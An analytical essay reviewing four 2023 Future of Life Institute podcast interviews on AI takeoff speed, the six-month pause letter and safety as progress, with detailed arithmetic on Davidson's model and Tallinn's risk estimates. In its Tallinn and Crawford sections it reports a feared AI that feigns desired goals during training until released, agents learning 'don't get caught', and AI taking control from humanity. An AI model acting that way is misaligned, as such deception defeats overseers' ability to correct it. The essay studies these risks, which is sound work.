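# The Future of Life Institute Podcast, July to September 2023: AI takeoff speeds and governance

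## The episodes and their background

The Future of Life Institute Podcast publishes long interviews about emerging technologies and threats to humanity's future. Between July and September 2023 it released four interviews on advanced artificial intelligence, totalling nearly seven hours. The guests were the investor Jaan Tallinn, the social scientist Robert Trager, the researcher Tom Davidson and Jason Crawford, who writes on the history of technological progress. OpenAI had released its language model GPT-4 that March, and governments were starting to consider rules for AI. On 21 July, the day Crawford's episode came out, the White House announced voluntary safety commitments by leading AI companies.

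### The publisher and its stake

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) is a nonprofit that works to reduce catastrophic and existential risks from AI, biotechnology, nuclear weapons and climate change. Existential risks are those that threaten humanity's survival. FLI makes grants, runs educational outreach and advocates its views at the United Nations, in the US government and in European Union institutions. Tallinn helped set it up in 2014, according to the London Futurists podcast, where he was also a guest. Gus Docker is the regular host of FLI's podcast.

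FLI took part in the debate its podcast covered. On 22 March 2023, a week after GPT-4 launched, it published an open letter asking for a six-month halt to the development of more powerful systems. Chace describes the letter in *Jann Tallinn on the London Futurists Podcast* as a change of strategy, since FLI had until then called for debate. Nick Gillespie of Reason magazine credits Tallinn with organising it and says the signatories included Elon Musk, Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and 27,000 other people.

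In his July episode, Tallinn, a co-founder of the institute, defended its campaign on its own podcast. His interviewer, Nathan Labenz, was friendly and said in his introduction that he hoped to show that the "pausers" were more than Luddites. This affected how hard anyone pressed Tallinn on his reasoning, though it doesn't count against the reasoning itself. Crawford's subject was progress, with AI risk as one part of it, whereas the three guests before Tallinn (Roman Yampolskiy, Dan Hendrycks and Joe Carlsmith) had all come to talk about the dangers of AI.

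### What appeared, and who asked the questions

The copy of the Future of Life Institute podcast's feed on the directory Play Podcasts lists ten full episodes and a two-minute trailer for the quarter.

| Date (2023) | Guest | Interviewer | Subject | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 July | Jaan Tallinn | Nathan Labenz | AI risk and the six-month pause | 1 h 41 min |
| 21 July | Jason Crawford | Gus Docker (as regular host) | Progress, growth and AI risk | 1 h 25 min |
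| 20 August | Robert Trager | Gus Docker | International AI governance; security at AI companies | 1 h 44 min |
| 5 September | Makers of "Peace Through Prophecy" | Guillaume Riesen | "Imagine A World" 1: new ways of governing | 1 h 2 min |
| 5 September | Makers of "Crossing Points" | Guillaume Riesen | "Imagine A World" 2: inclusive design of AI | 52 min |
| 8 September | Tom Davidson | Gus Docker (as regular host) | How quickly AI could automate the economy | 1 h 56 min |
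| 12 September | Makers of "Core Central" | Guillaume Riesen | "Imagine A World" 3: one AI system for the world | 1 h |
| 19 September | Makers of "Digital Nations" | Guillaume Riesen | "Imagine A World" 4: nations without territory | 55 min |
| 21 September | Johannes Ackva | Gus Docker | Climate change | 1 h 40 min |
| 26 September | Maker of "To Light" | Guillaume Riesen | "Imagine A World" 5: longer lives and safe AI | 58 min |

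The Future of Life Institute presents the whole programme as Docker's. Its newsletter *'Imagine A World' is out today!* reported that September that he interviewed Trager, and Ackva names him as the interviewer in *New FLI podcast on tackling climate change*. The show notes for the Crawford and Davidson episodes don't name an interviewer, so he is assumed to have conducted those two interviews because he was the regular host.

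Docker speaks for less than a minute in the Tallinn episode, to introduce an interview by Labenz, the founder of the AI video company Waymark. Labenz recorded it for The Cognitive Revolution, a podcast he hosts with Erik Torenberg, which released it on 13 April 2023 as *Pausing the AI Revolution?* (2023). FLI republished it twelve weeks later. Tallinn was therefore speaking in the first three weeks after the open letter, and could not have been responding to anything that happened in May, June or July, including the White House commitments.

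The Ackva interview and the "Imagine A World" series are separate from the argument about AI. *Johannes Ackva on Managing Climate Change* (Future of Life Institute, 2023) covers energy sources, carbon taxes and emission scenarios. *Imagine A World* (Future of Life Institute, 2023) is an eight-part series in which Riesen interviews prize-winners from a contest FLI ran the year before for visions of a good future with advanced AI. The last three parts came out in October. Two of the imagined worlds are relevant to how people might govern AI. In "Core Central", by seven Cambridge academics, a single central AI system governs the world and nation states fade away. In "To Light", by Mako Yass of Auckland, AI developers agree on an inspection process, with tests that would reveal a system's real intentions before its release. FLI states in a notice with the series that it does not endorse the ideas.

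### What survives in writing

The Tallinn interview, which the Future of Life Institute labelled a *Special*, has two transcripts. The machine transcript renders Docker as "Gus Ducker", Tallinn as "Jan Talin" and the AI risk writer Eliezer Yudkowsky as "Eliezer Rutkowski". An article that Yudkowsky wrote for Time magazine appears as a "timepiece". More seriously, every paragraph is labelled "Speaker", so readers have to work out from the context who is talking.

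The transcript published with The Cognitive Revolution's *Pausing the AI Revolution?* has the names right and marks each change of speaker. It is the better text to quote from, but it also contains errors. In the machine transcript, Tallinn lists his smaller investments and mentions AI groups that are "not as well known" as DeepMind. The cleaner transcript omits the "not", which reverses the meaning. It is worth comparing the two when a quotation depends on a single word.

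The podcast app Metacast advertises transcripts of the other three interviews. FLI's pages for them give a sentence or two of description and a list of timed chapter titles. The titles show the topics discussed but are poor evidence of what anyone concluded. Future of Life Institute's *Jason Crawford on Progress and Risks from AI* includes a chapter headed "Slowing down specific technologies?", but the title doesn't reveal his answer. Future of Life Institute's *Tom Davidson on How Quickly AI Could Automate the Economy* (2023) has one called "AI takeoff in 3 years", which could be a forecast, a scenario or a claim that Docker wanted to test. The guests' reasoning is also on record in Crawford's essays, in Davidson's report and other interviews, and in the paper on international governance that Trager was about to publish when he spoke to Docker.

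### The terms

Most of the argument depends on how a few terms are defined. *Artificial general intelligence*, or AGI, means AI that can do essentially all cognitive tasks at least as well as people can. Usage varies, and Labenz remarked to Tallinn that people were using the term without agreeing on its meaning. The show notes for "To Light", for instance, define it more strictly, as a system more capable than a human at all tasks, which, read literally, includes physical tasks such as plumbing and surgery. Two forecasters can give dates many years apart only because they define AGI differently.

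A model such as GPT-4 is a very large set of numbers, its *weights*, which determine its output for a given input. A computer sets the weights in a *training run*. It feeds the model enormous amounts of text, has it predict the next fragment of a word, measures the error and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce it, repeating this an immense number of times. Anyone who copies the finished weights has the model, which is why Trager's episode on governance has a chapter on cybersecurity at AI companies.

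*Compute* is the amount of calculation used to train or run a model. For a decade, more compute, more data and better algorithms had produced more capable models, and according to Tallinn, the largest training runs of early 2023 were experiments costing hundreds of millions of dollars. Few organisations could pay for one, so a rule about large training runs has to reach only a small number of companies, at least while the price stays high. A *frontier model* is a general-purpose model at or near the highest capability of its time, and the *pause* that FLI wanted was a temporary halt to training anything more powerful than the best existing model.

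*Alignment* is the work of making an AI system pursue the goals its developers intend. This is hard because training selects for weights that predict well without showing developers how the predictions are made. Tallinn outlined for Labenz how methods of building AI have changed. In the 1980s, programmers built "expert systems" by interviewing specialists and coding their rules by hand, so anyone could inspect the result. Later systems learned from examples that people had labelled. Large language models learn from large amounts of text with little sorting beforehand, and developers understand them less than either of the earlier kinds of system.

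*Takeoff* is the transition from moderately capable AI to fully capable AI, and takeoff speed is how quickly it happens. Luisa Rodriguez, interviewing Davidson for 80,000 Hours' *How quickly AI could transform the world*, described takeoff as the step from "kind of OK" AI to AI that can do everything humans can. Davidson measures it more precisely, from when AI could do 20% of cognitive tasks to when it could do all of them. Takeoff speed is separate from the date AGI arrives. AGI could be thirty years off and still come with a takeoff of a few months, or takeoff could already be under way and last for decades.

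### AI in mid-2023

GPT-4 was a few months old when the first of these episodes appeared, and people were still finding out what it could do. Labenz, who had tested it for dangerous behaviour, said it scored around the 90th percentile on the American bar exam. Developers had shown that it could use other software as tools, but few products yet relied on this. Early "agents" such as AutoGPT, which let a language model carry out a series of steps towards a goal, were a novelty. When Labenz asked guests on his own podcast which AI products they would recommend, about two thirds named ChatGPT and little else.

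Labenz told Tallinn that the public was hearing from Yudkowsky at one extreme and from people who dismissed AI as hype at the other. Tallinn thought it more likely than not that language models would lead to the dangerous systems he had worried about since 2009, but he allowed that progress might level off and that researchers might need a new approach.

FLI's September newsletter gives an idea of the political mood, as seen by an organisation that wanted regulation. It reported a survey by the Artificial Intelligence Policy Institute and the pollster YouGov in which 82% of American voters favoured moving more slowly and deliberately with AI, and 64% supported a policy of licences, safety evaluations and independent audits for advanced models. I would not rely heavily on the second figure if the survey were the only evidence of such support, because one question combined all three measures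 and a respondent who liked any of them had reason to agree.

Governments had also begun to act. According to the same newsletter, the UN Secretary-General had announced an advisory body on AI, a committee of the British House of Commons had urged quick regulation and listed twelve main risks, and Britain would host an international AI Safety Summit on 1 and 2 November. The summit came more than seven months after FLI's letter and was held to discuss action, not yet to set rules.

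### Where the guests part ways

That pace is one reason takeoff speed matters so much. If AI needs decades to go from useful to fully capable, governments can hold many such summits and correct what goes wrong, but a three-year takeoff would leave time for only a few. Davidson's interview covers how fast the change could come and which bottlenecks might slow it.

Tallinn and Crawford differ over whether to slow AI development. Tallinn wanted a halt to the largest training runs. Crawford's chapter titles point to other remedies, including insurance, subsidies and "bug bounties" (rewards for people who find and report faults), and one title treats safety as part of progress. The value of a delay depends partly on takeoff speed, Davidson's subject, because six months is a much larger share of a short takeoff than of a long one.

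A pause or a milder rule also raises the question of who could make companies and states comply. FLI's letter had signatures but no power to compel. The Future of Life Institute's *Robert Trager on International AI Governance and Cybersecurity at AI Companies* (2023) covers the incentives of governments and companies, ways to verify compliance, control over AI supply chains, and Trager's proposal for an international body that would certify states, rather than individual companies, as meeting safety standards.

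## How fast AI could automate cognitive work: Tom Davidson

Tom Davidson published a long study of takeoff speed ten weeks before his interview with Docker came out, and the interview follows the study closely. He was a senior research analyst at Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker now called Coefficient Giving. According to 80,000 Hours, he had studied physics and philosophy at Oxford, taught science at an East London comprehensive school and worked as a data scientist.

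*What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (Davidson, 2023) estimates a median takeoff of about three years, starting from AI that could "readily automate" 20% of cognitive tasks. The argument rests on a feedback loop. Developers use more compute and better algorithms to train a model that can do more tasks. Some of those tasks are AI research, so research speeds up and the next improved model arrives sooner. Tallinn also warned about this prospect of AI developing AI.

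The loop doesn't require a sudden breakthrough. In *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds*, published on Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander compared the forecast to skiing down Mount Everest, where the slope is continuous but still terrifying.

### From 20% to 100%

Davidson admits that the 20% starting point is fairly arbitrary. A single success such as self-driving vehicles might reach 5%, and by 50% AI could already have transformed the economy. He weights each task by what people earned from it in 2020, which makes 20% a demanding threshold. World output was about $100 trillion a year and roughly half of it went to workers, so a fifth of their work was worth some $10 trillion. He put the AI of 2023 below 1%.

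Cognitive tasks include much more than office work. In the full *Takeoff speeds report*, Davidson counts a plumber interpreting what he sees and hears, choosing a plan and deciding each movement. AI that could do 100% of cognitive tasks could do the thinking part of every job, but a person or machine would still have to do the physical part.

"Readily" means that adapting the work to AI must be profitable, and that organisations must be able to do it within a year if they make it a priority. "Automate" means that there must be enough chips to run copies of the AI in place of everyone who does the task. These conditions can be met before AI has replaced any workers. Davidson is forecasting capability, which he distinguishes from how fast AI changes the world. He thinks the speed of that change is probably more important, but harder to predict because regulation, safety concerns and scarce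 equipment all affect it.

### How far there is to go

Davidson treats takeoff as a journey, in which time is roughly distance divided by speed. He measures distance in *effective compute*, which is physical compute multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms. If new algorithms get the same result from a tenth of the calculation, each operation counts as ten. For the largest training run, three quantities multiply together:

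effective compute = algorithmic efficiency × operations per dollar × dollars spent

Davidson's best guess is that training AI to do every cognitive task takes 10,000 times as much effective compute as training AI to do 20% of them. He considers anything from ten times to 100 million times plausible.

Davidson based this estimate on several rough comparisons. OpenAI used about 300 times as much compute to train GPT-3 as to train GPT-2, and he guessed that two more improvements of that size might cover the gap, which would make it about 90,000-fold. A comparison with human brains gives a smaller gap. In the data he uses, a 10% bigger brain is associated with about five extra IQ points, so a brain ten times as big would add about 120. If a model ten times the size needs 100 times the training compute, the gap is only 100-fold. But the gap would exceed 100,000-fold if the last tasks required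 training on problems that take a month to work through, when ten-second problems were enough for the first 20%.

He calls the IQ extrapolation heroic, and it is the weakest of these. It assumes that AI abilities improve together, but an AI can be far better than people at one task and very bad at another. A limited system might therefore automate a lot of work long before AGI, which would widen the gap.

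Davidson also uses training compute to set an upper bound on the gap. AGI might need 10^36 operations with 2020 algorithms, and a single training run has already used 3 × 10^24. He gives the bound as 7.5 factors of ten, but the difference between those numbers is 11.5 factors of ten. The error seems harmless because he then derives an upper bound of nine from the limits of existing AI.

### How eight years becomes three

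The first estimate leaves out help from AI. For a while, companies can quickly enlarge their biggest training run by giving it a growing share of the world's AI chips. Davidson estimates that effective compute would at first grow by about 0.7 factors of ten a year, then by 0.4 once that share stops rising. At an average of 0.5 a year, effective compute would take eight years to grow by four factors of ten.

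He then turns to a fuller simulation, the Full Takeoff Model. The research group Epoch AI coded it and ran the experiments, as its *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds* describes. At each time step, the program calculates the effective compute of the largest training run and converts it into the share of tasks that AI can automate. It uses that share to calculate how much AI adds to research and economic output, then updates algorithms, chips and spending for the next step. A more careful treatment of human investment alone lengthens takeoff to about twelve years, and adding AI's own contribution shortens it to five.

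To estimate that contribution, suppose AI takes over a fraction *x* of the tasks. People move to the remaining 1 − *x*, and output rises by a factor of at least 1/(1 − *x*). Output can rise further because many more AIs than people can work on the automated tasks, but the tasks AI can't do eventually limit it. With Davidson's best guess for that bottleneck, the upper limit is 1/(1 − *x*)³. Automating half the tasks therefore multiplies output by between two and eight, and automating three quarters multiplies it by between four and 64. The same reasoning applies to research. How close the increase comes to the upper limit depends on how well plentiful work of one kind can make up for scarce work of another, and Davidson had only weak evidence about that.

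An illustration with simpler numbers than Davidson's shows how much acceleration can matter. Closing a 10,000-fold gap takes four tenfold steps, or four years at one step a year. If each step takes half as long as the one before, the total is 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 = 1.875 years, and it would stay under two years however many steps were added. If the steps don't get shorter, each additional step takes another year. Much of the disagreement about takeoff is therefore about whether the steps keep getting shorter.

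The last two reductions come from varying the inputs. Davidson and Epoch AI ran 10,000 simulations, drawing values from ranges he thought reasonable. The median gap fell to about 2,000-fold and takeoff to about four years, because a very large gap is impossible if AGI turns out to be fairly easy to train. Allowing AI research to be easier to automate than the rest of the economy shortened takeoff to three years.

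### Why AI research might come first

Most AI research happens on a computer. Davidson told 80,000 Hours that most of the work at OpenAI and DeepMind could be done from a laptop, though someone stacking chips in a data centre might keep that job for a while. AI research also has no retail customers to reassure and faces fewer regulations than fields like medicine, so he expects shorter delays before AI is used in it.

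In 80,000 Hours' *Tom Davidson on how quickly AI could transform the world*, Davidson suggested that AI able to do 20% of cognitive tasks in the wider economy might already do 40% or 50% of those in AI research. By the lower formula above, 40% automation makes research about 1.7 times as productive. The feedback loop would therefore be running before the point from which he measures takeoff.

This makes the early stage easy to miss, because an economist watching total output would see little change while research was already accelerating. It also makes the three-year figure sensitive to an assumption about one industry. If AI handles routine programming well but struggles to choose which experiments to run, human judgement becomes the bottleneck and the gain stays close to the lower formula's estimate.

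### The full range

The three-year median sits in the middle of a very wide distribution. The table compares the simulation with Davidson's personal estimates.

| Percentile | Simulated takeoff, years | Davidson's own estimate, years |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | 0.3 | not given |
| 3rd | not given | 0.1 |
| 10th | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| 20th | 1.2 | 0.8 |
| 50th | 2.9 | 3 |
| 80th | 7.6 | 10 |
| 90th | 12.5 | 20 |
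| 99th | 28 | not given |

The simulated figures cover only the runs that reach full automation by 2100. Davidson gives the 90th percentile as about 11 years elsewhere in the study. His own estimates are more spread out in both directions. He added about ten percentage points to the chance of a takeoff shorter than a year, mostly because progress might jump, and otherwise lengthened takeoff by about 30% to allow for the time it takes to gather data, deploy AI and move staff to new jobs.

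Someone who accepts all of Davidson's reasoning should still give about a 10% chance to a takeoff of under four months and about a 10% chance to one of more than twenty years. A government that plans only for a three-year takeoff would be poorly prepared for either. The result also depends on how hard AGI is to build. When Davidson lowered the median training requirement by a factor of 100,000, the median takeoff fell to 1.7 years.

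### Benchmarks, bottlenecks and markets

The episode has a chapter on benchmark scores and economic impact. A model can pass a bar exam without changing how law firms work, so rising scores might be a poor guide to takeoff. Davidson's definitions partly address this objection, because a task counts as automatable only if organisations could profitably hand it to AI within a year, which exam results don't establish. He also sees the difficulty of fitting AI into existing jobs as a reason to expect a *faster* takeoff. If a system has to be nearly as good as a person before it is worth reorganising work around it, useful partial automation arrives only shortly before full automation.

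The drawback of this definition is that there is currently no straightforward way to measure the percentage of tasks. Davidson acknowledges this in the *Takeoff speeds report*, where he describes the percentage as a quantity taken from his growth model.

Hardware is the more serious bottleneck. Better chip designs require factories, which take machines and time to build. Davidson accounts for this by assigning a fixed share of tasks to physical capital, which neither people nor AI can replace. His "wild guess" is that unlimited AGI with no extra equipment would multiply world output by only about six, but progress in hardware research by about 100. For research on algorithms, the scarce equipment is the compute needed to run experiments.

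Davidson accepts that AI researchers would still need to run experiments, but argues that a billion of them would put enormous effort into running each experiment efficiently, in laboratories that may now stand idle half the time they could be in use. This argument is more convincing for wasted capacity than for tests that take months however well they are scheduled. Davidson lists multi-month training runs among the possible bottlenecks to software progress, and he leaves data out of his model. If good data or realistic training environments are scarce, takeoff could be slower than any of his simulations that depend on compute alone suggest.

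The interview closes with one of the better historical arguments for a slow takeoff, which comes from board games. AI took decades to go from beginner to champion at chess, Go and draughts, so it would be odd for it to cross the human range in most paid work in under ten years. Davidson replies that investment grew more slowly in those fields and that the programs did not speed up their own development. He adds that AI spent most of those decades overtaking amateurs, whereas employers pay professionals, whose range of ability is narrower. He still calls the tension a very important subject for further work.

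Docker's chapter on whether the market predicts a fast takeoff raises a different doubt. Investors who expected explosive growth would bid up shares in the companies likely to profit. They would also expect to be much richer and so have less reason to save, which would push up long-term interest rates. If neither has happened, many people with money at stake disagree with the forecast.

Davidson already assumes that investors will be slow to notice AI's economic potential. In his model, spending grows at its usual pace until AI can readily automate about 6% of tasks, when the world "wakes up" and investment rises sharply. Calm markets in 2023 are therefore compatible with a fast takeoff later. But the assumption doesn't explain why investors would overlook something worth trillions of dollars a year. Davidson calls his treatment of investment "hacky", and the market argument challenges that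 part of the model.

### AGI by 2060, and what happens if someone stops

In the interview chapter "Hard to avoid AGI by 2060", Davidson argues that for AGI to stay out of reach until 2060, its training requirement probably has to be very large and the gap between AI that can do 20% of tasks and AGI has to be narrow. Even if AGI needs a vast training run, a wide gap means that much weaker systems can already do 20% of tasks, and they arrive early enough to help build the rest. A narrow gap delays that help, so AGI arrives later but takeoff is faster.

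The results of Davidson's simulation are less certain than the chapter title suggests. The median year for full automation is 2043, but the 80th percentile is 2070, so at least a fifth of the runs miss 2060 by a decade or more. More than a tenth don't reach full automation this century. Trent Kannegieter reviewed the study and gave five arguments for a later median date, and Davidson encouraged him to publish them.

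Davidson's forecast allowed for ordinary testing and gradual release, but not for companies holding back a system for more than six months out of caution. This is a large omission, but Docker and Davidson spent only about a minute and a half on what happens if models fail safety evaluations. A failed evaluation would lengthen takeoff only if it stopped the developer, and would lengthen it substantially only if competitors stopped too.

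He had told 80,000 Hours that he hoped for such a coordinated slowdown. Without one, he thought it conservative to expect AI capabilities to improve 1,000-fold in a single year once AI could do all of the laboratories' research. The compute used to train such a system could run perhaps 100 million copies of it. He put the chance of AI taking control from humanity by 2070 at close to 20%, up from a little over 10% a year earlier, partly because a faster arrival leaves less time to prepare.

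### Software on its own

Much of that fear concerns what happens after AGI, when algorithms could improve without waiting for new chip factories. Davidson estimated from past data that each time the total research effort put into AI software doubles, the software's efficiency doubles about 1.25 times. Once AI does the research, more efficient software also lets the same chips run more AI researchers. Each doubling of efficiency would then arrive sooner than the last if that figure stayed above one, but progress would slow again if it fell below one. He thought acceleration more likely than not, and expected AI far beyond human ability within a year of AGI.

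A value of 1.25 is not far above the threshold, and Davidson calls the spending estimate behind it shaky. He assumes that software efficiency doubles every 2.5 years before AGI, which he considers conservative, but after AGI he starts from a doubling roughly every year. His forecast of a very short step to superintelligence therefore relies on a more optimistic reading of the same uncertain record than his forecast of a three-year takeoff does.

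In the month of the interview, Davidson gave a talk on this narrower question at the AI company Anthropic, *Takeoff speeds presentation at Anthropic*. He guessed that software, including better data, prompting and tools as well as algorithms, had driven about half of AI progress over the previous five years. He said that AI able to fully automate AI research might make software progress ten times faster, though bottlenecks might prevent this. He and Daniel Eth later wrote the Forethought paper *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*. Compute for experiments matters most to that question, because it is the only input that better software cannot directly produce.

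### What the model predicts along the way

Some of this can be checked before AGI arrives. Davidson reports the median doubling times of two quantities across his simulations, at various distances from full automation.

| Years before full automation | Doubling time of software efficiency, years | Doubling time of world output, years |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.9 | 21.1 |
| 5 | 2.4 | 8.4 |
| 2 | 1.2 | 2.4 |
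| 1 | 0.2 | 0.7 |

Software progress hardly changes pace between ten and five years before full automation. Its pace then doubles by two years before, and increases another sixfold in the final year. An AI company that sees no clear acceleration in its own research could therefore be five years from full automation or fifty. A sustained doubling of the pace would be evidence that the research loop works, but it would not show how large the remaining gap was or whether the loop would continue despite a shortage of chips for experiments.

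Flat productivity statistics would be evidence against rapid adoption of AI, but they wouldn't show what the systems could already do. The output column assumes that firms adopt AI as soon as it can do the work, and Davidson says the resulting growth rates are too high for that reason. In the *Takeoff speeds report*, he warns that economic signs may appear only long after dangerous capabilities do, so a government that waited for growth figures to confirm a takeoff could lose most of its time to respond.

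## Whether to slow AI down: Jaan Tallinn and Jason Crawford

Jaan Tallinn wanted the largest training runs to stop in the spring of 2023, and he did not want governments to wait for growth figures or any other sign that a takeoff had begun. He told Nathan Labenz that developers could not tell what their systems were aiming at and were already rushing to hand AI development itself over to AI. Jason Crawford took both dangers seriously, but he wanted engineers to solve these problems while development continued.

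### Selecting for behaviour

Tallinn argues that chimpanzees don't decide the planet's future because humans are more capable. He thinks AI is unlikely to stop at the human level, so humans could lose control in the same way. He doesn't think AI would have to be conscious for this to happen, only very competent.

Training makes the problem worse because it selects for behaviour. Many motives could produce the same behaviour, and training picks one more or less at random. Tallinn compares this with evolution, which selected humans for reproducing but gave them drives that worked much better in their ancestors' surroundings than they do today. He is most scared of a system that realises it is in training and pretends to have the desired goal until its developers release it.

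He calls the method "summon and tame". A company summons a mind it doesn't control, looks at what has arrived, and then tries to tame it. He thinks this works only while the mind is fairly weak.

Labenz added that people are poor judges of what models produce. His company generates scripts for short adverts, and he found it hard to tell whether a new model was better than the last. Even in direct comparisons, people preferred GPT-3.5's answer to the stronger GPT-4's about 30% of the time. Some of that is surely taste, and picking the worse advert is very different from missing a deception. Tallinn's argument shows that good behaviour is compatible with bad motives, but not how often training produces them.

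Tallinn named AI that can develop AI better than human researchers as the most dangerous threshold, though Labenz had expected him to name deception. He argued that anyone who delegates a decision gives up some control over the outcome, and in this case AI would build the most capable systems on the planet without human help and perhaps without consulting a human. He distinguished this from Anthropic's "constitutional AI", in which a model checks answers against written principles, because that method uses AI to constrain AI, not to build its successor.

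### Why six months

The letter came out a day after an internal FLI call on 21 March. Tallinn said its purpose was to create common knowledge, because many people, including some inside the laboratories, were privately worried and didn't know how many others were. Company leaders had also said they might one day need to slow down, without saying when, and the letter proposed that they do so immediately.

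The six-month figure went in and out of the drafts. Tallinn's final reason for keeping it was that such a pause would give people confidence that a pause was possible. If companies refused an indefinite halt, everyone could say they would have accepted a shorter one, but refusing six months would leave no such excuse. *Don't slip into binary thinking about AI* (2023) quotes the letter as asking for "at least" six months.

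This answers the complaint that nobody could solve alignment in half a year, since the figure was never an estimate of how long the research would take. It doesn't settle when the pause should end, which Labenz asked about twice. Tallinn hoped for progress in interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, and for tests at each stage of a training run that would give some guarantee about the result. He named no standard a company would have to meet and said only that the acceptable risk was above zero.

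A more awkward objection is that companies needed several months to prepare their next big models anyway. They could have complied without changing their plans, so compliance would have shown very little about whether they would accept a pause that required sacrifices. Chips would also have kept improving during the pause, so the first training run afterward might have been a bigger jump than the one it replaced.

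On China, Tallinn answered that Chinese laboratories were racing less hard than the American ones, which were racing each other, and that Chinese culture was less tolerant of releasing a system nobody could control. He half joked that a technology boss who released one might disappear. He made this argument only for the near term, and expected international agreements on compute to matter more and more after about two years. This was a fair defence of a short American pause in 2023, but by his own timetable it no longer applied by 2025.

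### What seven per cent adds up to

Tallinn put the risk of a life-ending disaster at between 1% and 50% for each tenfold increase in the compute used for training. His single estimate was the geometric mean, about 7%. He thought five or six more increases were feasible, after which humanity would be "more likely dead than not".

This is wrong if the risk is a constant 7%. If each increase carries an independent risk *p*, the chance of surviving *n* of them is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. At 7% each, the total risk is 30% after five increases and 35% after six.

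| Risk per tenfold increase | After five | After six | Increases needed to pass 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1%, his lower limit | 5% | 6% | 69 |
| 7%, the geometric mean | 30% | 35% | 10 |
| 12.5%, see below | 49% | 55% | 6 |
| 25.5%, the arithmetic mean | 77% | 83% | 3 |
| 50%, his upper limit | 97% | 98% | 2 |

The choice of average therefore determines whether the odds become even after ten increases or after three. Tallinn expected each increase to take six to 18 months, so ten would take five to 15 years and three would take one and a half to four and a half years.

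Neither average is necessarily correct, because a range doesn't show how likely each value inside it is. A geometric mean suits someone who thinks in ratios and considers a risk between 1% and 2% as likely as one between 25% and 50%. But for that person 7% is only the middle value, and the high values pull the expected risk up to about 12.5%. The expected risk is what compounds, and over six increases it reaches 55%. Tallinn's conclusion is reasonable given his range, though it doesn't follow from the figure he took from it.

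It also matters whether the risks are independent. Suppose every increase carries the same unknown risk, equally likely to be 1% or 50%. The first increase carries a 25.5% risk, but the cumulative risk is 51% after five increases and only 52% after six, because if people survive the first five, the risk per increase is probably 1%. Tallinn might reply that the risk should rise as systems become more capable, in which case surviving earlier increases is little evidence that the next one is safe.

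This arithmetic doesn't make the inputs more reliable, because they are his judgement and rest on no record of similar events. When asked whether the world had just survived a 7% risk with GPT-4, he wanted to say no, but he thought it would have been unreasonable to be confident beforehand that the risk was below 1%.

### Investing in the race

Tallinn had invested in about half a dozen companies doing fundamental AI research, including DeepMind and Anthropic. The Cognitive Revolution describes this as a way to support the teams he trusted most on safety and to have influence in those he feared might take too much risk. He told founders that he was investing his own money and could give up profits. He also tried not to own too much of any company, because he didn't want to speed it up.

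Labenz brought up a leaked fundraising document, according to which Anthropic wanted to raise about $5 billion and spend $1 billion training a model. Tallinn couldn't comment on whether the document was accurate because he was an investor in the company and a board observer. But he said that if it was, it was strong evidence of a race between American companies that was "going to get us killed".

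Tallinn said Anthropic defended itself by arguing that safety researchers need the newest models, because some abilities and dangers appear only in those. He thought this made a lot of sense. He also found more of a safety culture at Anthropic than at DeepMind, but considered such differences secondary because he thought every large training run endangered everyone. Labenz pointed out that if nobody trained the next model, nobody would need to study it. Tallinn preferred the approach of Conjecture, another company he had invested in, which combined weaker models into more predictable systems.

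The interview contains little evidence that Tallinn's investments gave him influence over the AI companies. He didn't know whether DeepMind was slowing down, and his position at Anthropic kept him from discussing the most relevant news about the company. He may have had private influence that he couldn't describe, but his public comments support the letter more than they support the investments.

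### Safety as a kind of progress

Crawford doesn't offer numbers of his own to set against Tallinn's. In *The EA-Progress Studies War is Here, and It's a Constructive Dialogue!* (2024), he and Clara Collier, who edits Asterisk magazine, disagreed about whether anyone should produce such numbers. Crawford said that people in the progress movement tend to refuse when there are too many unknowns. Collier distrusted the numbers too, but replied that forecasts about AI over a few years rest on technology that already exists, and that complete agnosticism is itself a strong claim. Her argument is stronger, because a decision to continue AI development also depends on a view of the odds, even an unstated one.

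Crawford does take the danger seriously. Six days after FLI's letter, he published *Four lenses on AI risks* (2023) on his blog, The Roots of Progress, comparing AI with four more familiar things. As software, it will have bugs, some of which will appear only in use. As a complex system, it could seem stable and then collapse, as financial systems do. It may also be an agent whose interests differ from those of the people it works for. Some agents learn to follow the rules, he wrote, and others learn "don't get caught". His last comparison is with a more advanced culture or a more intelligent species, which might keep humans as pets or wipe them out through neglect.

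The last two resemble Tallinn's deceptive system and his chimpanzees. Crawford recognised that how much people worry depends on whether they find the final comparison far-fetched or obvious. He did not yet offer any solutions.

Crawford's general approach is "solutionism", which means admitting problems early and expecting to solve them. In The Roots of Progress' *A plea for solutionism on AI safety*, he told fellow enthusiasts for technology to stop dismissing the risks. He argued that safety is an achievement of progress, as much a part of it as wealth is. His other reason was political. People were already worried, and he argued that they would adopt a plan that stopped development if nobody offered one that let it continue.

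Crawford's favourite example is Underwriters Laboratories, which American fire insurers sponsored after electrical wiring began burning down buildings they had thought safe. Its engineers bent and soaked wires, bought goods on the open market to check them, and tested a ten-cent toaster that caught fire within six minutes. By 1923 they had tested more than 35,000 types of electrical appliance. Crawford says in *Progress happens because solutions create new problems to solve* that buyers would pay more for a product with the laboratory's label, so manufacturers had a reason to pay for the tests.

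This history adds some detail to the podcast's chapter on insurance, subsidies and bug bounties, which lasts under three minutes. An insurer who must pay for accidents has a reason to find out what causes them, and a subsidy can fund safety work that no customer would buy. Insurance, subsidies and bug bounties could all help with faulty software in cars or power stations. Insurance is poorly suited to the disaster Tallinn describes, because there are no past claims from which to set a premium and no insurers or policyholders would be left afterward.

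### Learning from failure

The fire insurers discovered the problem by losing buildings. A reader who replied to the LessWrong copy of *A plea for solutionism on AI safety* saw the difficulty with learning this way and distinguished two kinds of solutionism. The optimistic kind assumes that mistakes are mild, so people can learn by trial and error. The pessimistic kind assumes that safety is possible but very hard to achieve, and that a single mistake could doom everyone. Someone who holds the second view might well want to halt AI progress until researchers know how to proceed, which is roughly Tallinn's position.

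Crawford replies that societies have become better at acting before a disaster. Companies tested self-driving cars far more thoroughly than anyone tested the first cars. But the people designing those tests had a century of crashes to learn from. His account of drug safety is also less reassuring than he intends. An American law required safety tests from 1938, after a toxic medicine had killed more than 100 people, but government scientists did not publish thorough guidelines for those tests until 1959. A law could similarly require AI tests about two decades before anyone knows how to do them thoroughly.

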